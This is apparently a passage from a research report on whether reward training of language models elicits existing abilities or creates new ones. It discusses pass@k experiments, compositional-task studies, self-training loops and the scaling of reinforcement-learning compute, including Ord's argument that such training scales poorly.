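Both sides of the dispute can accept these results, because a better base model would give reward training either more abilities to elicit or more material for building new ones. The changes in the probabilities of individual moves are more informative. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also raised some correct moves from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three choices, but in other positions it reinforced a wrong move that the model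 already favoured.

Shen and colleagues describe the low-probability moves as nearly absent before training. That is too strong for a threshold of 5 per cent, since a model that plays a move 4 per cent of the time will play it at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. Rare moves become a serious obstacle when a puzzle needs several in sequence. The same model would solve a puzzle that needs three such moves about once in 15,600 attempts. But the larger models solved roughly the same share of puzzles within 16 attempts before and after reward training, which suggests that most of the gain was in reliability. Their written analysis also became broader rather than deeper, and they still struggled with continuations longer than five moves.

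Another chess experiment shows that the type of example used before reward training matters too. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on different kinds of chess data before applying reward training. Examples that gave only the best move led to the strongest play, but the model's written reasoning often failed to match the move it chose. Training on sequences of several moves led to similarly strong play, with reasoning consistent with the chosen move. Several measurements taken before reward training, including how often the model made things up, predicted how well it would play afterwards.

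Habits of reasoning are part of what a base model supplies. According to Qu, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) identified four that accompany successful reward training: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the desired answer. In a Countdown puzzle with a target of 16, working backwards might mean noticing that 16 is 4 more than 12 and then trying to make 12. Models that lacked these habits improved less under the same training, probably because training can't reinforce successful checks if a model never checks its work. After further pretraining on text rich in these habits, a model that had previously stopped improving continued to improve.

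Problem difficulty matters as well as habits. Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled pretraining, mid-training and reward training together in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL*. According to Qu, they found that the gains from reward training depended strongly on whether the problems lay near the edge of what the model could already do, and that moving part of a fixed compute budget to mid-training could make the later reward training generalise much better. An experiment that starts from a raw base model may therefore understate what a laboratory can achieve by preparing the model first.

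Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a model is ready for reward training. Qu cites work by Kang and colleagues (2025) in which models that scored higher after supervised fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse than lower-scoring ones after identical reward training. The share of problems a model could solve when given many attempts was a much better predictor of its final performance.

### Whole solutions, separate parts and missing parts

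Qu argues that whether reward training creates abilities depends on what the model can do before that training. Qu proposes measuring how often a model produces complete correct solutions and how reliably it performs each part when told which part to do. These two measurements give three main cases.

When a model already produces whole solutions, even if rarely, reward training can make them more frequent. Most experiments in which base models catch up after many attempts fit this case. When a model can do each part but almost never combines them, training has to teach it to do so, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues. When a part is missing, reward training has little to reinforce, and the developer may need to teach that part by example first.

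Some of the apparent conflict in the evidence comes from comparing different kinds of test. On one mathematics benchmark, the base model solves 96 per cent of problems within 256 attempts, which leaves almost no room for new abilities to show up, whereas an artificial task with a withheld combination is designed to leave that room.

To test the scheme, Qu used two operations on five-digit numbers. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, with 9 followed by 0. Starting from 41972, doing F and then G gives 49724, while G and then F gives 19727. The problems required sequences of two to four operations that included both F and G, and a program checked every step. Qu gave three small models different kinds of practice by supervised fine-tuning, then applied the same GRPO training to each. The table shows accuracy with one attempt, before and after GRPO:

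| Practice before reward training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

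The models that had practised F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly by itself. Multiplying those success rates would predict nearly 100 per cent on every sequence, but each model failed all 64 attempts at all 150 test problems. Knowing which operation comes next and carrying the result forward is evidently a separate skill. Fine-tuning on single operations may even have taught the models to stop after one.

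Reward training did nothing for two of these three models, because they never produced a success to learn from. Qu found that the third, Gemma, had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before reward training began. Those few successes, perhaps one in 20,000 attempts, seem to have been enough for learning to begin, and Gemma went on to solve nearly half of the test problems.

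A hundred examples of mixed sequences were also enough for reward training to work on the other two models. They solved only about 5 or 6 per cent of the problems after seeing the examples, but 45 and 31 per cent after reward training. The share of problems they could solve within 64 attempts also rose in these runs, so the training did more than make the models reliable on a few problems they could already solve.

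The results fit the first of Qu's measurements better than the second. The models that had seen G only inside mixed sequences scored almost zero on G alone, but reward training improved them. They needed an occasional complete solution, whether or not they passed the test for each part. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that measuring the parts improves the prediction.

Mastering the parts was therefore not enough in Qu's experiment, although single operations were enough for many of the chains that Wang and colleagues tested. The difference may lie in how naturally a model continues from one step to the next. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model also had easier problems to practise on, since ordinary steps could solve 60 per cent of its training set. Qu's problems all required both operations, so a model that could not combine them had no easier problems to learn from.

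### Supplying the first successes

A developer can raise the difficulty more gradually by building harder problems from ones the model already solves. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this by making one problem depend on the answer to another. For example, the first problem might be to find the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. In the combined problem, X is this sum, Y is X − 6, and Y replaces a number in the second problem. The model has to solve both to get the final answer, which a program can check as before.

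When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a standard set of 12,000 problems, the share it solved on every attempt levelled off at about 75 per cent, leaving only about 3,000 problems useful for training. Joining problems together makes failures more common again, because the chances of success on each part multiply. In a separate test, a small model got every attempt right on 81.5 per cent of single problems but only 41.4 per cent of joined ones.

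After ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 16.6 per cent on four hard mathematics benchmarks. Training on joined pairs of problems raised this to 20.2 per cent, and moving in stages from single problems to pairs and then triples raised it to 26.3 per cent. These are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the model can now solve problems that it would previously have failed to solve even with hundreds of attempts. The method also requires the model to be able to solve the original problems.

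*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a method for problems on which a model's every attempt fails. In each round, the model first attempts every training problem 256 times to find the limit of its ability. The researchers then choose ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it doesn't solve in 256, staying as close to those two cutoffs as possible. A teacher model writes worked solutions to these 20 problems, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them. They then train it with GRPO on problems chosen to include both hard ones and enough that it can sometimes solve. After three rounds, there were fewer training problems that the model never solved.

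The researchers tested the method on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, it raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed a problem 256 times, the trained model solved 226. It also failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded, a much better balance of gains and losses than Wu and colleagues found in the prolonged training they examined.

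The size of the improvement is less certain than these numbers suggest. For one of the five models, the paper counts 86 unsolved problems, but its own benchmark scores imply only 53. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each and only 15 per cent of MATH500, possibly because the test cut off its long answers. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish sooner. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reward training did better than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

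The main results do not include a model that received the teacher's solutions without the reward training, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Sixty worked solutions over three rounds are too few to cover much mathematics, which suggests that they mainly got the model started on problems it could then practise. Those first successes came from another model, but a laboratory training the strongest model in existence has no better teacher and would have to get them from human experts or from easier problems that lead up to the hard ones.

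## Whether elicitation would set a ceiling

The argument from elicitation to a ceiling rests on three claims:

1. Reward training only selects among things the base model can already do.
2. What the base model can do stays close to the human work in its training text.
3. The base model is fixed.

If all three claims are true, reward training can at best produce a model that reliably does what skilled people have already done, so it would not lead to superintelligence. The experiments with small models mostly test the claim about selection, and they support it fairly well for short training runs. The other two claims get less attention, although the conclusion depends on them just as much.

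### What a network can output and what it has learned to do

Yue and colleagues found that base models often overtake their post-trained versions when both get enough attempts. In 2025 that finding set off an online debate about what it means for an ability to already be "in" a model. One participant who argued that elicitation sets a ceiling distinguished what the network can output, which is any text at all, from what its learned procedure can produce.

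A network that has learned to act as a calculator still gives the word "duck" a tiny probability after "2 + 2 =", but nothing in the arithmetic it has learned leads to that word. If someone forced the network to write "duck", its internal activity would be noise rather than calculation.

The defender's other example was a proof from the year 3000 that settles P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Someone could force Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, to write out that proof token by token, but the defender held that its internal activity while doing so would not correspond to any thought the model could have. On this view, extra attempts at first add unlikely but genuine lines of reasoning, and beyond some number they add only noise. Reward training would then find the best reasoning available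 before that point, but nothing beyond it.

This limit is useful because it doesn't depend on how many attempts someone allows, but it is much harder to measure. Researchers have no agreed way to distinguish an unlikely thought from noise inside a network, so they can't say whether a given solution lies beyond the limit.

The main reply was that pass@k also fails to measure whether reward training has taught a model something outside the base model's learned procedure. Even if it has, the base model could win at large k simply because its attempts are more varied. Another part of the reply was that repeated updates can make rare internal processing common enough for the model to build on. Over a long run, training could move the model away from what its original procedure was likely to do and towards anything the network can represent.

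Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment with an artificial language supports the reply in principle. Reward training produced shortcuts that were absent from the pretraining data, so it changed the learned procedure itself. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary language models, where most of the measured changes are small adjustments to choices for which the base model's predictions were already uncertain.

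One participant in the debate tried to settle it by measurement. They asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a short script to transpose a matrix, then looked up the probability that the older GPT-4 base model gave each token of the answer. The average log-probability was −0.90 per token, compared with −1.87 for text the base model wrote itself in response to the same request, so the reasoning model's script was more predictable to the base model than the base model's own writing. But over 200 tokens, these averages give probabilities of about 1 in 10^78 for the script and 1 in 10^162 for the base model's text. Neither figure measures how often the base model would write a working script of any kind, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

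The defender also made an argument that doesn't depend on pass@k. They accepted that more reliable steps can turn a long task from almost impossible into routine, but answered that such gains run out once every step is reliable, and that abilities exponentially beyond the base model's need not be impressive. Greater reliability does keep extending the length of the tasks a model can complete, though the kinds of step stay the same. At 99.9 per cent reliability per step, a model completes a chain of 693 steps half the time, and at 99.99 per cent, a chain of about 6,930.

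The defender's opponent partly agreed. If reward training only drew out what the learned procedure could already do, the result would be unremarkable by the standards of a strong superintelligence, though the opponent rated base models' full range of abilities more highly than the defender did. The opponent may have conceded too much, because a model using only familiar steps can still go far beyond the people it learned them from.

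### How familiar steps can give superhuman results

A model can outperform everyone whose writing it was trained on by pooling their judgement. Suppose 101 experts answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right on about 98 per cent of the questions. A model that predicts these experts well will nearly always give the majority's answer the higher probability. If further training makes the model always choose its most probable answer, it will beat each expert by about 38 percentage points, even though that training has only elicited information the model already contained. The method fails where most of the experts make the same mistake, because the mistake is then the most probable answer.

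Breadth helps in a different way, by bringing together techniques from separate specialties. A science with 100 specialties has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Someone who has mastered two specialties covers one pair. For many of the triples, there may be nobody alive who knows all three specialties well. A problem that needs a known technique from each could then stay open for decades, even if every part of its solution has been published. Teams of specialists partly make up for this, but someone on the team has to recognise that a colleague's technique is the one they need.

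A model can also make far more attempts than a person. If it finds a proof once in 10,000 attempts and a reliable program checks each one, 30,000 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing a proof. A mathematician who tried one new approach every working day would need about 120 years to make 30,000 attempts.

In mathematics, models have already gone beyond human work. The podcast host Patel (2026) remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that OpenAI's GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. A long and unusual combination of known steps might be enough to solve one. Even so, solving one means that past human achievement is not the limit in that field, even if models are limited to known kinds of step.

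The ceiling argument also needs the limit to fall below the best humans, but "close to human work" could just as well mean slightly above them. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, discussed related questions in September with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. According to 张's Chinese account of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Patel pointed out that the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen almost in a straight line since the 1980s. Yet when the programs crossed the human range, experts went from always winning to never winning.

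The Elo formula shows why. A player's expected score against an opponent is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A program rated 400 points below the best human scores about 9 per cent against that person. At 400 points above, it scores 91 per cent, and at 800 points above, 99 per cent. A ceiling a few hundred points above the best human would therefore still leave humans with almost no chance. Millidge replied that AI could avoid such a crossing only if its progress levelled off first, and that the crossing already looked very close.

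Chess is a favourable comparison because a single number measures a player's strength. Superintelligence, as this report defines it, would require the same kind of crossing in virtually every field, including those where progress is slow.

### What AlphaZero had that other fields lack

DeepMind's AlphaZero, the earlier example, became superhuman at chess after about 44 million games against itself. It learned without human games, so it had no human repertoire to limit it.

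At each position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The program then uses the rules of chess to look ahead through hundreds of possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Afterwards it trains the network to suggest the better move immediately and to predict the final result of the game. The improved network makes the next search better too, so at every stage the network can learn from moves slightly stronger than those it would suggest without search.

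Chess meets several conditions that make this possible. Its rules are fixed and completely known, so the program can work out the exact consequences of any move and determine the winner without error. Playing a game requires only computation. Even a network that plays at random wins some games, so it has successes to learn from at the start.

Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting the same conditions. Its rules are fixed, and a proof checker applies them without error. But a network with random weights would never write a valid proof of any length, so pretraining has to supply the first successes. Someone also has to find suitable problems, because there is no opponent to keep the difficulty right. Programming comes next, with tests that catch many but not all errors. In medicine or management, the effects of a decision can take months to appear, and no set of rules lets a program calculate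 them in advance.

An imperfect checker does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a model finds a correct answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. It will then accept about 100 wrong answers for each correct one, and reward training on the accepted answers would mostly teach the model to make mistakes that the checker misses. For even half of the accepted answers to be correct, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in 10,000. The rarer correct answers are, the more accurate the checker has to be, which makes it hard for training to take a model far beyond human ability in fields where people or other models do the checking.

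Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's, objected on similar grounds to predictions of rapid self-improvement. Wu argued that a model can only improve on a measure that someone has defined, and that most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel answered that good general measures exist, such as the error in predicting unseen text, or the time a model needs to master a video game it has never seen. Patel added that methods invented for narrow tasks often turn out to be general, as did the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, which researchers invented for translation. This is a reasonable answer about measuring the progress of AI as a whole, but it is less help to someone training a model to edit video, because a model can get better at predicting text without anyone having found a way to score an edit.

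On the panel, Schulman and Millidge gave similar reasons when Patel asked what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Schulman thought models lack good judgement and can't check their own work well enough. Each new model amazes people, Schulman said, and then "it starts to feel dumb after a month or so". Millidge described a future in which AI is extremely good at everything people can put into a benchmark or a training environment, but some gap remains between those and the real world. Millidge considered this unlikely, because reward training already improves models on tasks outside the training set.

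### Training the next base model on earlier solutions

AlphaZero's method has a rough counterpart for language models, which works by replacing the base model:

1. A reasoning model makes many attempts at each of a large number of problems.
2. A program checks the attempts and keeps the correct ones.
3. The developer cleans these up, for example by cutting out the dead ends.
4. The developer adds the cleaned solutions to the training data of a new base model.
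5. Reward training begins again from the new model.

When OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared, some outside observers guessed that much of their purpose was to produce training data. Every problem that o1 solved could become a training example for its successor, o3.

The new model can surpass the old one because it is trained only on the old one's successes. If the old model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a new model would learn little from copying a typical attempt, but a checker can pick out the correct one to train on. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised success at every number of attempts they tried, so even on their evidence, imitation can expand the range of problems a model can solve. It remains an open question whether training on a model's own best solutions can do the same.

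That depends on whether the solutions help with problems that no model has solved yet. Suppose a model solves easy problems in 1 of 10 attempts, medium ones in 1 of 1,000 and hard ones in 1 of 100,000. It can collect plenty of solutions to the easy and medium problems but very few to the hard ones. If training on these solutions also makes the next model 100 times better at the hard problems, that model will solve them once in 1,000 attempts, and the following round can collect those solutions too. If the improvement doesn't carry over, the new model will only have memorised what the old one found by searching, and the hard problems will stay out of reach. The experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest something in between, since the gains from training carried over to moderately harder versions of familiar problems but faded on the hardest ones.

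In 2025, sceptics doubted that the loop would achieve much. Nobody had shown that it worked at the scale of pretraining, and other groups had roughly matched the benchmark scores of o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, by training on only 15,000 to 120,000 problems. If so few problems bring most of the benefit, reasoning training might be a one-off improvement, and useful checkable problems might run out before anyone could test it at scale. AlphaZero didn't have this difficulty, because each of its 44 million games was a new problem. One of these sceptics still thought that a one-off improvement, combined with steadily better pretraining, might be enough to accelerate AI progress sharply within a few years.

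A rough calculation shows how large the step to pretraining scale would be. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens. A training set of that size would hold three billion solutions of 10,000 tokens each. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a model would have to write 30 quadrillion tokens to find that many. Mid-training needs much less data. A million solutions would total 10 billion tokens, and finding them at the same success rate would take 10 trillion tokens of attempts.

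Mid-training is also where the loop seems to matter most today. Millidge told the panel that people had badly underrated it. By 张's account, he said that large amounts of synthetic reasoning data bring a model about 80 per cent of the way to where it will be after reward training, which then makes finer adjustments. This is a rough figure from a conversation, but it would explain why reward training appears to change so little in many experiments. When earlier reasoning models wrote the synthetic data, a new base model starts out with much of what they learned by reward. Anyone comparing that base model with its reward-trained version would then credit pretraining with abilities that an earlier round of reward training had helped to produce.

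In 2026, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training sets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which had improved pretraining more. They found that data explained more of the progress than architecture did, and that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. So synthetic text can improve pretraining as well as later stages. But synthetic text can include rewritten web pages as well as checked solutions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of checked solutions.

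OpenAI has released measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an internal model, predict code held out from their training. Leading laboratories rarely release such measurements. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads them as confirmation that pretraining continues to improve. The improvement could come from larger networks, better human text, model-written solutions or all of these, and better prediction of code does not guarantee better reasoning. But the cause matters less to the ceiling argument than the fact that the base model keeps changing.

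Developers can improve base models without such a loop. Microsoft AI used no text written by language models in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1, and tried to remove such text from the sources it collected. It gave more weight to science, mathematics and code in mid-training to prepare the model for reward training.

Researchers hold the base model fixed in experiments to measure the effect of reward training by itself. Developers have no reason to do the same, so the third claim in the ceiling argument is much more accurate for the experiments than for the industry.

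### What repeated training can lose

Repeatedly training models on their own output can also make them worse. 张 reports that Schulman told the panel that reward training makes models' output less diverse. In fiction, for example, they return to the same themes and give their characters the same names. Schulman was more worried about developers copying from one another. Many open-weight models have learned from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude, and Schulman said that they now all write like Claude, with the same verbal habits.

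In mathematics, the danger is that a rare but useful method disappears. Suppose a model uses a method in 1 per cent of its solutions to one type of problem, and the developer keeps 100 of the model's solutions to that type of problem to train the next model. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 uses the method. If each generation learned only from the one before, the method would have about a 10 per cent chance of lasting five generations, even if its share returned to 1 per cent whenever it survived.

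Developers can guard against this by keeping the original human text in the training data and by choosing solutions that differ from one another. A new base model trained on this mix regains much of the variety that reward training removed from its predecessor. Loss of diversity is therefore a more serious problem for one model that a developer keeps training indefinitely than for a series of new ones. Schulman's worry about copying is harder to address, because more and more of the new text that developers gather from the web will have been written by a few similar models.

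Continued training can also make a model lose general abilities it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. O'Neill said this begins to happen when developers use supervised fine-tuning to make hundreds of small updates to a model, for instance to adapt it to one company's work. It also happens with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides a weaker one on text the weaker one has written. Reward training changes the weights much less, so it preserves more of the earlier abilities but, O'Neill said, can add only a limited amount of new knowledge.

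A model can gain a great deal of skill from very little new knowledge, so O'Neill's remark supports the ceiling less than it seems to. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, which fit on a page, and became superhuman by working out their consequences. A language model can improve at mathematics in much the same way, but it can't work out the side effects of an untested drug this way, because they don't follow from anything it knows. The remark therefore counts most against reward training in fields where progress depends on new facts.

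Millidge came closest to endorsing a ceiling for a single base model. Millidge said that learning new things is in tension with keeping old ones, and that a model trained indefinitely from the same base will approach a limit. That is why developers eventually train a new base model. All three researchers expected the cycle to speed up, from a new model about every three months to one every week, then every day and finally every hour. O'Neill gave the early example of Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Every five hours, Cursor tests an updated version on internal benchmarks and releases it only if it has improved.

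Training a large model from scratch takes far longer than an hour, so hourly updates would have to add knowledge to an existing model. That depends on solving the problem of forgetting, in which adding new knowledge damages what the model learned before.

O'Neill raised the possibility that the whole approach has a limit, which new base models of the same kind would not remove. The limit would come from the gap between today's recipe, a transformer with reward training, and the best learning system that could run on a chip. O'Neill compared AI progress with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which looks like one smooth trend but took many separate inventions to sustain. In O'Neill's account, pretraining had begun to give diminishing returns when reward training restored the trend. If reward training's returns also diminish, progress could level off until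 a person, or perhaps an AI system, invents the next method.

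## How results grow with training compute

Researchers can test O'Neill's worry about diminishing returns by measuring how much a model improves as they use more compute for its reward training. The results fit simple curves, but curves that fit the data so far can give completely different predictions for larger amounts of compute.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They found that a model's pass rate, the average share of its attempts that succeed, follows an S-shaped curve:

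R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reward training and R(C) is the resulting pass rate. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the limit that the curve approaches, and Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 30 per cent and A is 60 per cent, the curve gives these pass rates:

| Compute | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
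| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 × Cmid | 32.7% | 30.3% |
| Cmid | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 × Cmid | 57.3% | 59.7% |
| 100 × Cmid | 59.7% | 60.0% |

With B = 1, the first tenfold increase beyond Cmid adds about 12 points and the next adds about 2. With a larger B, the same total gain occurs over a narrower range of compute.

Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, after supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems not used in training. Khatri and colleagues compared individual design choices in runs of up to about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half and gave a limit of 64.5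 per cent.

This prediction depended heavily on the type of curve. Researchers usually fit pretraining results with a power law. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same run, using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a limit of 100 per cent. Leaving out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the limit to 74 per cent.

Some design choices changed the limit, while others mostly changed how fast the model approached it:

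| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Limit rose from 52% to 61% |
| A different formula for turning rewards into updates (CISPO or GSPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher limit |
| Longer answers, from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher limit, slower start |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher limit, slower start |
| A larger model | Higher limit, and it passed the smaller model with a sixth of the training compute |
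| Generating attempts continuously while training | Similar limit, reached faster |
| Different ways of rescaling advantages | Little difference |

The precision result counts against reading such a limit as the ceiling of the base model. The program that generates the attempts and the program that updates the weights calculate slightly different token probabilities, and more precise arithmetic reduces the mismatch. It also raised the limit by 9 points with the same base model and problems, so the lower limit came from a numerical fault in the training.

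Whether a change affects the limit or the speed of training also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues took the precision fix out of the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model reached about the same limit. Returning to the DAPO formula mainly slowed training. The limits varied by up to 1.5 points across three repeats of the same run, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

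### Why a limit on a test is not a limit on ability

A pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so any model that keeps improving will eventually produce a flattening curve. The Elo formula for chess ratings shows how this can hide steady progress. Suppose each problem is an opponent with a fixed rating, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 400 points to the model's rating without limit. The model's success rate on a problem is then

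1 ÷ (1 + Cmid ÷ C)

where Cmid is the compute at which the model and the problem are evenly matched. This is the S-shaped law with R₀ = 0, A = 100 per cent and B = 1. The model gains 400 points with every tenfold increase in compute, but the test stops registering the gains once the model solves nearly everything on it.

Khatri and colleagues' curves flatten well below 100 per cent, so the model still had problems left to solve. But even a plateau at 60 per cent can be temporary if a test mixes easy and very hard problems. For example, if 60 per cent of the problems have a Cmid of 1 unit of compute and the other 40 per cent have a Cmid of 10 million, the pass rate after 1,000 units is 59.9 per cent and seems to have stopped rising. After 10 million units it is 80 per cent. A single S-shaped curve fitted to the first 1,000 units would not predict the later rise.

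The fitted limit also applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. In these experiments, more compute meant training on the same 52,000 problems again. Adding new problems, allowing longer answers or starting from a better base model produces a different curve.

In runs with small batches, the pass rate on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising while scores on other benchmarks stalled. A rising curve therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is getting better at other kinds of problems.

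### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Two developers reported in 2026 that their results were still growing log-linearly, which means that each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), from Meta, reports this growth in both pass@1 and pass@16 on the problems used for training, along with rising accuracy on tasks the model had not seen. Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that training made the model more reliable without making its reasoning less varied. However, base models needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

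Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes log-linear gains in mathematics and code over thousands of training steps, starting from a model that had never been trained on reasoning traces. During the run, however, the developers switched to newer base models and raised the maximum answer length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The gains therefore combine the effects of more reward training, better pretraining and longer reasoning, and can't show how a single base model responds to more compute.

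To carry progress over to a new base model, Microsoft AI fine-tuned it on about a million successful solutions from the earlier training, which was enough to match the old model's performance. This is a small version of the loop described in the previous section, in which one model's solutions help train the next. Using solutions from several strong versions of the old model gave better results in later reward training than using solutions from the final version alone, possibly because they were more varied.

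A log-linear curve and an S-shaped one can be almost identical over the range that researchers have measured. In the earlier example with limits of 30 and 60 per cent, a straight line can match the S-shaped curve exactly at three points and then diverge:

| Compute | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cmid ÷ 3 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Cmid | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 × Cmid | 52.5% | 52.5% |
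| 9 × Cmid | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| 27 × Cmid | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| 81 × Cmid | 59.6% | 75.0% |

No one could tell from the first three rows alone whether the limit was 60 per cent or much higher. Shen and colleagues used a straight line for their chess models because their runs were likewise too short to locate a limit.

Cheng and colleagues tested both laws by fitting them to the first 200 steps of their runs and then training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps very well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions for mathematics and for the average score were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute, but predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. A forecast about superintelligence might have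 to extend much further, to thousands of times the fitted compute.

Scaling laws may predict results accurately in one environment but not in another. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted laws to runs in Craftax, a game environment, and tested them on runs with 10 or 100 times as much compute. The predictions were accurate, but the best achievable results did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. The paper therefore argues that there is no reason to expect every reinforcement learning environment to have scaling laws.

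### Ord's case that reward training scales poorly

Even if log-linear growth continues, it may require too much compute to go far. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in reward training compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent.

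The line for training is therefore about half as steep. Because the scale is logarithmic, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in training as in inference, so Ord concludes that matching 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reward training. Ord's readings of the training chart give a factor of about 4,300, which is close enough for a rule of thumb. In a later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3, 10,000 times more reward training raised the score from 26 to 88 per cent, which supports the rule.

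Ord then compares the models at different answer lengths. o3 had about 10 times as much reward training as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 was about three times as efficient as o3. This second comparison supports the rule less, because Ord uses the rule to infer that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reward training.

To compare reward training with pretraining, Ord starts from the jumps between successive GPT models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies estimated that a similar gain would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord doubles the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, which means one such jump would take a million times more reward training. This figure combines several rough estimates, one of them from board games, so it could easily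 be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The increases were affordable at first because reward training was such a small part of the total. A tenfold increase becomes more expensive as that part grows:

| Reward training, relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Increase in total training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |
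| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's reward training had reached the scale of its pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that one or two more tenfold increases in reward training would end the period of cheap gains.

Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. It rests on a few points from charts whose compute axes originally had no numbers, although Ord found a version with relative values. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI had little reason to make reward training efficient while it was so cheap, and that better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve rose more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. Doubling the slope would remove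 the whole difference Ord found between training and inference. Those runs used much less compute than OpenAI's, so they don't establish the slope for current frontier models, but they are a good reason not to treat the o1 slope as fixed.

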